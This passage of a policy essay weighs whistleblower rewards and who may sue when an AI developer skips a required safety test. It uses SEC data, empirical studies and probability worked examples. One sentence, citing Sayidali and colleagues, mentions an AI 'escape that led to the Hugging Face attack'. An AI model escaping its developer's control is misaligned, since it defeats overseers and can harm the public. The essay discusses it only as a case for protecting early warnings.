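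These limits affect the reward only. A compliance officer may still send a tip, and the SEC may act on it.

Everyone in these groups except the lawyers can qualify if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. Otherwise, they must give the information to a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer and wait 120 days. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from when the employee learned the information.

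An ordinary employee therefore has 120 days to report to the SEC and keep the date of the internal report, while a compliance officer has to wait 120 days to qualify for a reward.

### The same limit applied to safety teams

It is unclear whether an AI safety evaluator has "compliance" duties. When testing for dangerous capabilities was voluntary, it looked more like research. But SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an evaluator who checks that the promised tests took place is also checking that the company obeys the law.

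Suppose a reward law for AI copied the SEC's limit and a court treated safety evaluators as compliance staff. If A attended the meeting as an evaluator, A would be excluded at first, despite having the best evidence. B and C would probably remain eligible because their jobs are elsewhere. The rule also generally excludes information obtained from an excluded person. If A confirmed C's suspicion, C could not claim a reward for passing on A's account, but could still claim one for the calculation, even while A was excluded.

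It would also fit badly with SB 53, whose protections against retaliation cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A combined law would protect these employees when they speak up but make many of them ineligible for a reward.

The exceptions would help, but they would need rewriting. A's managers already knew about the cancellation, so A's 120 days would start at the meeting. A developer could sell the untested model for most of that time. The exception for urgent cases covers only the financial interests of the company and its investors. A could argue that a disaster would ruin both, but an AI law should explicitly cover danger to the public.

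There is still a sensible reason to treat safety staff differently. A manager who knows that an evaluator could earn millions by reporting a cancelled test may stop inviting evaluators to meetings, and an evaluator might be tempted to let a small problem grow into one with a large penalty. Requiring safety staff to report internally before going outside the company deals with that temptation and has few drawbacks. A wait of perhaps 45 days, with an exception for serious public danger, would give the company time to run the six-week test without leaving the public exposed for four months. Excluding safety staff completely would lose too much evidence, because few other people in the industry understand the tests.

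### Tips and awards in 2026

The SEC now brings far fewer cases than it did three years ago, according to figures in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The figures are for fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Tips | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 784 | 18,000 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 583 | 24,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 456 | 27,000 | About $60 million |
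| 2026 | 348 | 26,000 | About $158 million |

The SEC made 65 awards in 2026, up from 48 in 2025, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The average award was about $2.4 million. Smoak nonetheless says the agency continues to be stingy, and awards remain well below their 2023 level. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which runs a similar programme for derivatives markets, awarded more than $193 million in 2026, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen (2026).

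An award usually comes years after the tip, so the total awarded in 2026 is a poor guide to what the SEC's current cases will yield. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion that year but treated $235 million of it as already satisfied in a separate case (SEC, 2026). Even if it collected the remaining $860 million in full and every case had come from a whistleblower, awards at the maximum rate would total $258 million. Unless enforcement recovers, future whistleblowers will probably receive less in total.

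The number of tips is also misleading because two people sent many of them. They sent nearly 7,000 in 2023 and more than 14,000 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, and about 12,000 in 2025. Without their tips, the total was roughly 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is causing a surge of tips. The 2025 increase is consistent with that claim but does not show that AI was the cause, and the overall total fell slightly in 2026.

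Most tips earn nothing. In 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people, more than five times as many as it paid. Its listed reasons for refusing include that the information was not original, or that enforcement staff never received or used it. It also reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long. An insider considering the SEC therefore can't count on an award to make up for losing a job.

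### Who blows the whistle, and why

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to draw lessons for an AI reward programme. They chose 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields on subjects such as the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment afterwards. The researchers gave a range where the sources left some cases unclear.

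At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent. At least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive. Eight (27 percent) had a financial motive, but only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Only Markopolos might have acted solely for money.

The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence against rewards, because few of these people could have received one. The figure is also imprecise, because even if the 30 were a random sample of all whistleblowers, eight out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 12 to 46 percent.

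Beri and Baker acknowledge that they were not such a sample. The lists contain famous people whose warnings eventually succeeded and leave out those who were ignored or chose to stay silent, so the study cannot show why some people speak up and others don't. Fame probably also explains why only 13 percent sought anonymity.

This matters particularly for B and C. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers had what the study calls complete knowledge, meaning that they understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. People with partial knowledge may be rare on the lists because they stayed silent more often or failed to convince anyone, rather than because they had little to offer. The SEC's experience suggests that outsiders can be useful too. Beri and Baker cite its finding that 62 percent of whistleblowers were insiders, so more than a third were not.

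### Whether rewards improve tips

Rewards could increase the number of reports without improving their quality. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites a 2024 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, which found that rewards increase the volume of reporting. The article also reports that whistleblower advocates warn people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps refusing awards. Tips barely fell in the year after awards dropped to $60 million, but one year is a short time, and many informants may not follow award statistics.

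*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where qui tam rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The paper also found no sign that the stronger incentives had produced more frivolous suits.

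Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that larger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more suits, longer government investigations, and higher shares of suits that the government joined or that ended in a settlement. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted bad claims. This is the better evidence on the quality of claims, but it comes from people who had to hire a lawyer and file a complaint. An online tip form takes almost no effort to fill in, so it may attract weaker claims.

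Another worry is that payment might displace moral motives. Beri and Baker report that Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found conflicting evidence of this, but concluded that rewards make people more likely to report. They also cite a study of 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. These people most often named integrity, justice and altruism as their motives, even though a large reward was available. People tend to describe their own motives generously, but the study gives no reason to think that a reward drives principled people away.

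### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive tips about AI companies, investigate them and pay informants a share of any penalty. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. Most informants would be employees. Auditors could also report, but Beri and Baker suggest that they might get smaller rewards because they already have reasons to find violations. The office could also advise potential whistleblowers on whether they had reasonable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. That advice might be the most useful part of the proposal for C, who could learn what an innocent explanation would look like before accusing anyone.

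Critics of rewards fear that they would attract many false tips. Supporters of rewards for AI tips reply that false tips do little harm unless they lead the AI office to punish innocent companies. If that happened often, obeying the law would no longer protect a company from penalties, so it would have less reason to obey. That incentive would survive if the office filtered out the false tips. This reply is sound in theory but depends heavily on staffing. Supporters cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sorting tens of thousands of tips a year, and they want the AI office to be better funded.

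The size of the penalties is at least as important. The proposed award is 10 to 30 percent of the penalty, or more if penalties are low, because AI employees may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000, well below the $557,000 that Gitau and colleagues cite as median annual pay for engineers at Anthropic. If California also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires penalties above $1 million, a tip about a single violation would earn nothing. The EU's fines are large enough, since 10 to 30 percent of a €300 million fine would be €30 million to €90 million, but EU law gives the informant no share.

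An office also needs rules to enforce. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers obtain a regulator's approval before training and deploying the most capable models, and recommends stronger whistleblower protection to support this. It warns, for example, that a company might secretly use a model internally without approval. An employee could often recognise that violation more easily than a false sentence in a safety report, because the company either has approval or does not.

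### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would apply the SEC's reward model to export controls on advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects as a result of their information. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

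The likely claimants are people in the supply chain, such as a distributor's sales clerk or a technician at a foreign data centre. Their evidence would be more concrete than most evidence about AI safety, because a shipping record or a chip's serial number can show that hardware went somewhere it should not have. The rewards could be large, since the bureau can generally fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. An illegal $50 million chip sale could lead to a fine of $100 million and an award of $10 million to $30 million.

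Smugglers may work through shell companies that have no money to pay fines, in which case informants would get no reward. A defender of the bill could answer that informants would have more reason to report the distributors and manufacturers that can pay, which are also best placed to stop the trade. Foreign informants may need protection more than money. Beri and Baker suggest offering AI whistleblowers abroad S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with criminal investigations.

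The bill would not help A, B or C. It could bring large rewards for reporting smuggled chips, but a person who reported that a developer had never tested a dangerous model would still need to find a defrauded investor or a federal customer to get a reward.

### Fine-insured bounties

One proposal would give the whole fine to the first person who reports the violation. The website Extinction Bounties adapts this idea from the economist Robin Hanson and illustrates it with littering. If the fine for dropping a sweet wrapper were $1,000 and went to the first person to report it, people would watch for litterers, and some would make a living from it. People could buy insurance against the fine. An insurer that charged $10 a year for full cover would lose money if more than 1 percent of its customers littered, so it would choose its customers carefully.

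Applied to AI, the scheme would let any engineer, auditor or competitor claim the bounty if they had enough evidence to establish the violation. According to the site, professional bounty hunters would both detect and prosecute violations. This makes the proposal the closest of the three to a private suit. The insurance is its most interesting feature, because an insurer facing a very large fine would want to see a developer's test results before selling it a policy, and might notice the missing test without any help from A.

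Paying out the entire fine is a serious weakness because a developer that expected to be caught could have a friend report it first and hand the money back. Beri and Baker make the related point that rewards in general must be smaller than the penalty, or the two sides could profit by colluding. Letting the state keep part of the fine would only reduce the problem. If the state kept 30 percent of a $1 million fine, a developer with a cooperative friend would still lose only $300,000.

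Bounty hunters might also make reckless accusations or invent evidence. Extinction Bounties argues that they would avoid false accusations, which use up resources and earn nothing. That is reasonable for accusations that are sure to fail, but a company might pay to settle weak ones. The flood of suits over trivial patent markings shows that this risk is real.

Rewarding only the first person to report would favor some insiders over others. C could file as soon as the calculation was finished. A might need weeks to gather evidence and find a lawyer, and would then receive nothing, even if C's claim succeeded only because A testified. The SEC divides an award according to the value of each person's contribution, which is fairer and gives the second and third witnesses a reason to come forward.

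## Whether employees with inferential or partial evidence should qualify

B and C can already send a tip, and many whistleblower laws would protect them if they had good reason for their suspicion. It is harder to say whether a law on AI safety should also let them sue over the skipped test, or reserve that right for someone like A, who watched managers cancel the test. If A stays silent, B's logs and C's timetable may be the only evidence available outside management.

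### Why direct proof may be too much to ask

Developers divide safety work between teams and companies. LawAI notes that developers often hire contractors for jobs such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Gitau and colleagues count contracted evaluators among the best-placed witnesses to safety problems. A contractor who knows that it never received the model may not know whether the developer ran the test itself, and an engineer who knows that the test did not run at the developer may not know whether a contractor ran it. It is unclear how common this is, because no public study appears to have measured how many people at a developer know whether a particular test took place.

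Sceptics of letting employees with partial evidence qualify could point out that few of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study had only fragments. A better objection is that the division of work that leaves employees with fragments also makes those fragments misleading. The more teams share a task, the more likely it is that one of them has an innocent explanation. But that is mainly a reason to ask the other teams, and an investigator with legal powers can do that more easily than the employee can.

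Secrecy is another reason to accept incomplete evidence. Senator Chris Coons, who backs the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has long worried that technology companies know much more about their products' risks than regulators and the public do, according to his office (2025). *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI because trade secrecy can obstruct other kinds of disclosure.

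Both sources are about what outsiders cannot see, but the problem for B and C is that colleagues who know more may not talk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that staff might hold back even from reviewers checking the company's compliance, because staff may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement and may benefit when the company releases a model or its market value rises. A has both reasons to keep quiet and may also share the blame, so a rule under which only A qualifies relies on the person with the most to lose.

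Audits might deal with secrecy better than lawsuits based on thin evidence. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, warns in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can't Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025) that relying on whistleblowers instead of regulation puts enormous pressure on individuals. She wants both whistleblowers and regulation, which seems right, but Illinois's audits have not started and could come too late for a particular model.

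Requiring direct proof can also delay reports until after harm has occurred. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed its main financial whistleblower laws only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crisis. They ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

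This is a strong argument for protecting early warnings, but a weaker one for lawsuits, because a sealed qui tam complaint would rarely stop an accident in time. The predicted failure may also happen for a different reason than the one the employee gave, as it did in *Rockwell*. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim that a person who has inferred a violation should be able to sue over it, and that does not follow from their argument.

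### Whether first-hand reports are better

A rule that requires direct knowledge is based on the assumption that first-hand reports are more reliable. The inspector general for the US intelligence agencies once made this assumption explicit under the heading "FIRST-HAND INFORMATION REQUIRED" on a complaint form that the office has since changed.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined whether second-hand reports are credible, using more than 2 million internal reports made to over 1,000 listed American companies between 2004 and 2017. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), managers were 47.7 percent more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. Companies with more second-hand reports also tended to have fewer lawsuits and government fines. Stubben and Welch suggest that people rarely bother to pass on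 someone else's petty complaint, and that direct witnesses may stay silent because they took part in the misconduct.

But a manager who substantiates a report can still be wrong. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same kind of data, added experiments in which managers found first-hand reports less credible because they assumed the employee was acting out of self-interest. Part of the gap may therefore come from managers' beliefs about the people reporting. Second-hand evidence also differs from inference. An engineer who repeats what A said is passing on an observation, while C is drawing a conclusion about something that nobody may have observed. The study is a good reason not to reject B and C automatically, but it does not show that their conclusions are usually right.

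### What mistaken and dishonest claims could cost

Lawyers who defend companies worry about mistaken accusations, particularly now that filings are at a record high. Douglas Baruch, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, told Bantz that suits based only on data are "enormously expensive" to answer. His clients pay those costs, and he was talking about outsiders who search public records, but the same objection could be made to C's calculation. Justin Lugar, a former federal fraud prosecutor, suggested that the analysis in such cases should be good enough to substitute for an insider's account, which is a reasonable standard. B and C can come closer to meeting it than an outsider can, because they know which innocent explanations to check.

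A claim might also expose sensitive systems. LawAI warns that a law that protected public disclosure too broadly could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a model's dangerous abilities. Inference makes this problem worse in one respect, because the developer may have to reveal more to answer the claim. To disprove A's account, the developer might need to produce only the test results. If those results were incomplete or disputed, answering C could also require records of the developer's hardware, training schedule and contractors.

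The usual reply is to limit what employees disclose and to whom. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how staff could report violations of an international agreement to inspectors. Staff could give a high-level description and enough information to investigate further, but could not transfer models, data or code digitally except through technology that keeps them confidential. B could comply by naming the log and its dates. These limits work well for a tip, but information is harder to contain in a court case, because the developer's opponents can demand documents.

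Some employees may also accuse their employer dishonestly. Bigus and Momsen's (2023) survey of research concludes that protection from retaliation reduces the harm to whistleblowers but may also encourage claims without merit. The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*. Participants played employers who could misbehave, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who could investigate. Employers had a financial reason to dismiss less productive employees. One version of the game gave employees no protection from dismissal, and another protected any employee who made a report.

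| Result | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% |
| Less productive employees who reported misbehaviour that had not happened | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Easy protection produced more true reports, but also so many false ones that prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and employers misbehaved at least as often as before. In another version, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misbehaviour. They made far fewer false reports than under easy protection, and employers misbehaved less.

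The experiment gives a serious reason to worry about laws that protect every accusation. But its employees knew whether their employer had misbehaved, so a false report was a lie. B and C do not know, so they could be honest and still be wrong. The experiment also treated every report as reasonable, whereas a real court or agency can reject a baseless accusation. The results are therefore better evidence about employees who report opportunistically than about those who draw a mistaken conclusion.

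Finally, accusations could divert staff from safety work, because the people who run the tests would also have to explain what happened to those tests. Nobody appears to have measured this. The nearest evidence is that Joe Whitley, a defence lawyer at Womble Bond Dickinson, told Bantz that long AI-assisted complaints take more time to rebut, and he seems to have meant lawyers' time. The burden would depend heavily on the procedure. An evaluator might answer an official's question about one test in an afternoon, but could spend weeks on a lawsuit. A developer could reduce the time needed for either by keeping a signed record of every completed test.

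### How likely B and C are to be right

A hypothetical example shows how much partial evidence can be worth. Suppose developers skip 5 percent of tests like the one in B's case, and a gap like the one B found appears in the logs of 90 percent of skipped tests and 10 percent of completed ones. Completed tests can have gaps because some run on contractors' machines and logging sometimes fails.

Out of 1,000 tests, developers skip 50, and 45 of those leave a gap. They complete the other 950, and 95 of those also leave a gap. Of the 140 gaps, 45 come from skipped tests, so the probability that the developer skipped B's test is 45/140, or about 32 percent. This is more than six times the original 5 percent, but if everyone who found such a gap accused the developer of skipping the test, about two in three would be wrong.

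C's timing evidence can be added using odds. Before considering the evidence, the odds that the developer skipped the test are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The gap is nine times as likely when the developer skipped the test, which raises the odds to 9 to 19. If C's evidence is five times as likely when the developer skipped the test, the odds become 45 to 19, a probability of about 70 percent. C's evidence alone would give odds of 5 to 19, a probability of about 21 percent.

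The 70 percent figure assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent among skipped tests and among completed tests, meaning that a gap in the logs doesn't make a suspiciously short schedule any more or less likely within either group. Under this assumption, if short schedules occur with 60 percent of skipped tests and 12 percent of completed ones, 27 of the 45 skipped tests with gaps also have short schedules, as do about 11 of the 95 completed tests with gaps. About 70 percent of these 38 or so tests were skipped.

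This assumption could fail if the developer used a contractor. A test on the contractor's machines would leave a gap in the developer's logs, and it could also finish in less than six weeks if the contractor had more hardware. One innocent explanation would then account for both B's and C's evidence. If 38 of the 95 completed tests with gaps had short schedules for this reason, the probability would fall to 27/65, or about 42 percent. If C's evidence added no information beyond the gap, the probability would stay at 32 percent.

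Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger. If logging failures mostly affected long tests, few completed tests would have both a gap and a short schedule, so finding both would be more incriminating than one would infer from the 70 percent figure.

The probability that the company skipped the test also depends on how often developers skip tests, which nobody outside the companies knows. If they skip only 1 percent of tests, the probability is about 8 percent given the gap B found, and about 31 percent given both pieces of evidence. If they skip 20 percent, the probabilities are about 69 and 92 percent. So two people could agree about everything B and C found and still disagree about whether to accuse the company, because one trusts AI developers more.

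B can improve the estimate by checking an innocent explanation. Suppose contractors account for 65 of the 95 innocent gaps, and B confirms that no contractor ran this test. That leaves 30 innocent gaps and 45 from skipped tests, so the probability that this test was skipped rises to 60 percent without any help from C. But B should use only files B is allowed to open for this check.

### How sure is sure enough

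How probable a violation must be before someone acts depends on the cost of being wrong. Let W be the cost of acting on a false allegation and H the benefit of acting on a true one, compared with doing nothing. If the allegation is true with probability p, acting brings an average benefit of pH and an average cost of (1 − p)W. Acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)W, which is the same as p > W/(W + H).

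The threshold is 50 percent if the two amounts are equal, and 10 percent if a mistake loses only a ninth of what a success gains. The table applies the formula to three decisions, using invented amounts.

| Decision | W, if the allegation is false | H, if it is true | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and check a tip | $10,000 | $500,000 | 2% |
| Protect the employee from retaliation | $150,000 | $1 million | 13% |
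| Allow a public suit | $3 million | $2 million | 60% |

With these amounts, an authority should check a tip from either B or C, and the law should protect both. Neither alone has enough for a public suit, but together they do if their evidence is independent.

The threshold for a tip is low because officials can check it privately and with little effort. If each question took three days of staff time to answer, the developers in the example would spend 420 days on all 140 gaps. That would uncover 45 skipped tests, or one for just over every nine days of work. However, the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues suggests that W would rise if there were too many tips, because each false one could make officials less willing to examine the next.

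Protecting a mistaken employee costs more, since the company may have to keep or compensate someone it wanted to dismiss for a legitimate reason. But if the law protected only employees who turned out to be right, B would have a 68 percent chance of having no protection, and few people in B's position would come forward. Even employees who are right may not get protection quickly. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the study, describes a German nurse who correctly reported fraud by her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

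Lawmakers have mostly set a low threshold for how much evidence an employee needs. The EU protects reports of "reasonable suspicions", and American laws usually require a reasonable belief. Illinois's general whistleblower law requires only a "good faith belief" when an employee reports a substantial and specific danger, according to LawAI. A reasonable-belief standard is probably better for AI companies, because it gives employees a reason to check evidence such as hardware records before reporting.

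A public suit needs a higher threshold because a false allegation could cost the developer millions in legal fees, damage its reputation and expose confidential work. The benefit of a suit is also only what it achieves beyond a tip. If officials respond well to tips, a suit adds little, so H is small and the threshold is high. If they ignore tips, H is larger. If a suit were worth $20 million because no one else would act, the threshold in the table would fall from 60 to 13 percent, and B or C could justify suing alone.

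If an untested model might kill thousands of people, the formula supports an enormous H, and therefore a suit on almost any suspicion, only if the suit itself would prevent those deaths. A suit that stays sealed for a year and then produces a fine might prevent few of them. Extreme danger is a reason to check a weak tip the same day, but much less of a reason to start a slow lawsuit on weak evidence.

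### Five ways to decide who may sue

Employee D looks after the computing logs at another developer. D finds a gap just like B's and honestly concludes that nobody ran the test, but a contractor had run it. At the time of filing, B and D have the same evidence, so no rule based only on that evidence can admit B and exclude D. Rules can differ in how soon D's mistake is discovered and in who bears the consequences until then.

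If only employees with **direct knowledge** qualified, A could sue, but B, C and D could not. This rule is simple, and it would protect D's employer from a mistaken suit. But if A is afraid or was involved, the skipped test would go unchallenged in court. A could also be mistaken, because managers could have reversed their decision after A left the meeting.

**Reliable signs of a violation.** A court could accept inference if the employee gave specific facts that made a violation likely and addressed the obvious innocent explanations. Some courts already take this approach to missing invoices under the particularity rule, and this option would extend it to the violation itself. A would qualify. B would probably need something more, such as a cancelled reservation for the test, and C would need to know how much hardware the company had available. D might discover the contractor while preparing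 the complaint and drop the case. If not, D's complaint could get as far as B's, and the company would have to produce the results in court.

Under a confidential government check, an official would ask the developer for the test results before the employee could sue. A, B and C could start the process with the evidence they have. D's claim would probably end within days, without publicity or large legal bills. This is the most efficient way to separate B's claim from D's, because the developer can usually settle the matter with one document. The check resembles the seal period under the False Claims Act, except that the Act does not require the Justice Department to ask for such a document.

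The check would need a deadline and an order to preserve the logs. It could also reveal that someone had complained, which could expose B because few others can see the logs. Mechtenberg and colleagues discuss a 2016 model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in which an authority protects informants by not responding too predictably to reports. Officials could apply this by requesting the records of several tests at once and sometimes making such requests when nobody had complained. The main weakness is that an administration favouring the developer could conduct a superficial check or none at all.

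**Pooled claims by several employees.** B and C could sue together on evidence that neither could use alone, and A could join them later. It would be hard for them to find each other without alerting managers. A government office could keep reports confidential and connect employees whose reports concerned the same test. Callisto, an American nonprofit, similarly connects survivors of sexual assault who name the same perpetrator.

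Pooling could also help D, if a colleague in the group knew about the contractor. But it could make a mistaken accusation look better supported than it is. If D showed the gap to five colleagues and they all signed the complaint, it would have six accusers but still rest on one piece of evidence. The law should count separate sources of evidence rather than signatures. It would also need an exception to the first-to-file rule, so that C could not shut A out by filing early.

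**A suit only if the authority fails to act.** California's labour law already lets employees sue over some violations if the state does not take up the matter. A similar rule for AI safety would let A, B and C sue if the office was indifferent or overworked. But officials may also have taken no action because they checked and found nothing wrong. Suppose an office checks half of the 140 reports about gaps, chosen at random, and acts whenever it finds a skipped test. It would take no action on about 22 true reports and all 95 false ones. If B heard nothing, the probability that B was right would fall from 32 to about 19 percent.

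The authority should therefore have to tell the employee whether it checked. If it had seen the results, D would learn of the mistake and B would learn that the suspicion was unfounded or needed better evidence. If it had not looked, its silence would not be evidence of who was right, and the case for a private suit would be stronger.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct knowledge only | Can sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |
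| Reliable signs | Can sue | Can sue with stronger records | Needs facts about hardware | May sue by mistake |
| Government check first | Can sue if the check supports the claim | Same as A | Same as A | Claim probably ends in private |
| Pooled claims | Can sue, alone or with others | Can sue with C | Can sue with B | May learn of the contractor, or mislead others |
| Suit after official inaction | Can sue after the deadline | Can sue after the deadline | Can sue after the deadline | Can sue if nobody checked |

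No single rule works well for all four employees, but a combination of rules could. Any of them could report a reasonable suspicion and keep their job, and an official would then have perhaps 45 days to ask for the test results. If the official did not ask, or the developer could not produce the results, an employee could sue under seal. The employee would need direct knowledge, reliable signs or separate evidence from a colleague. The developer's failure to produce the results could itself count as a reliable sign.

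Under this arrangement, A could sue unless the developer produced genuine results. B and C could sue together, or separately if the developer had no results to show. C could not sue on the timetable alone merely because the official had failed to ask. This is a real drawback, because C is right. D would lose the claim but keep the job, and finding the contractor's report would have taken D's employer an afternoon.
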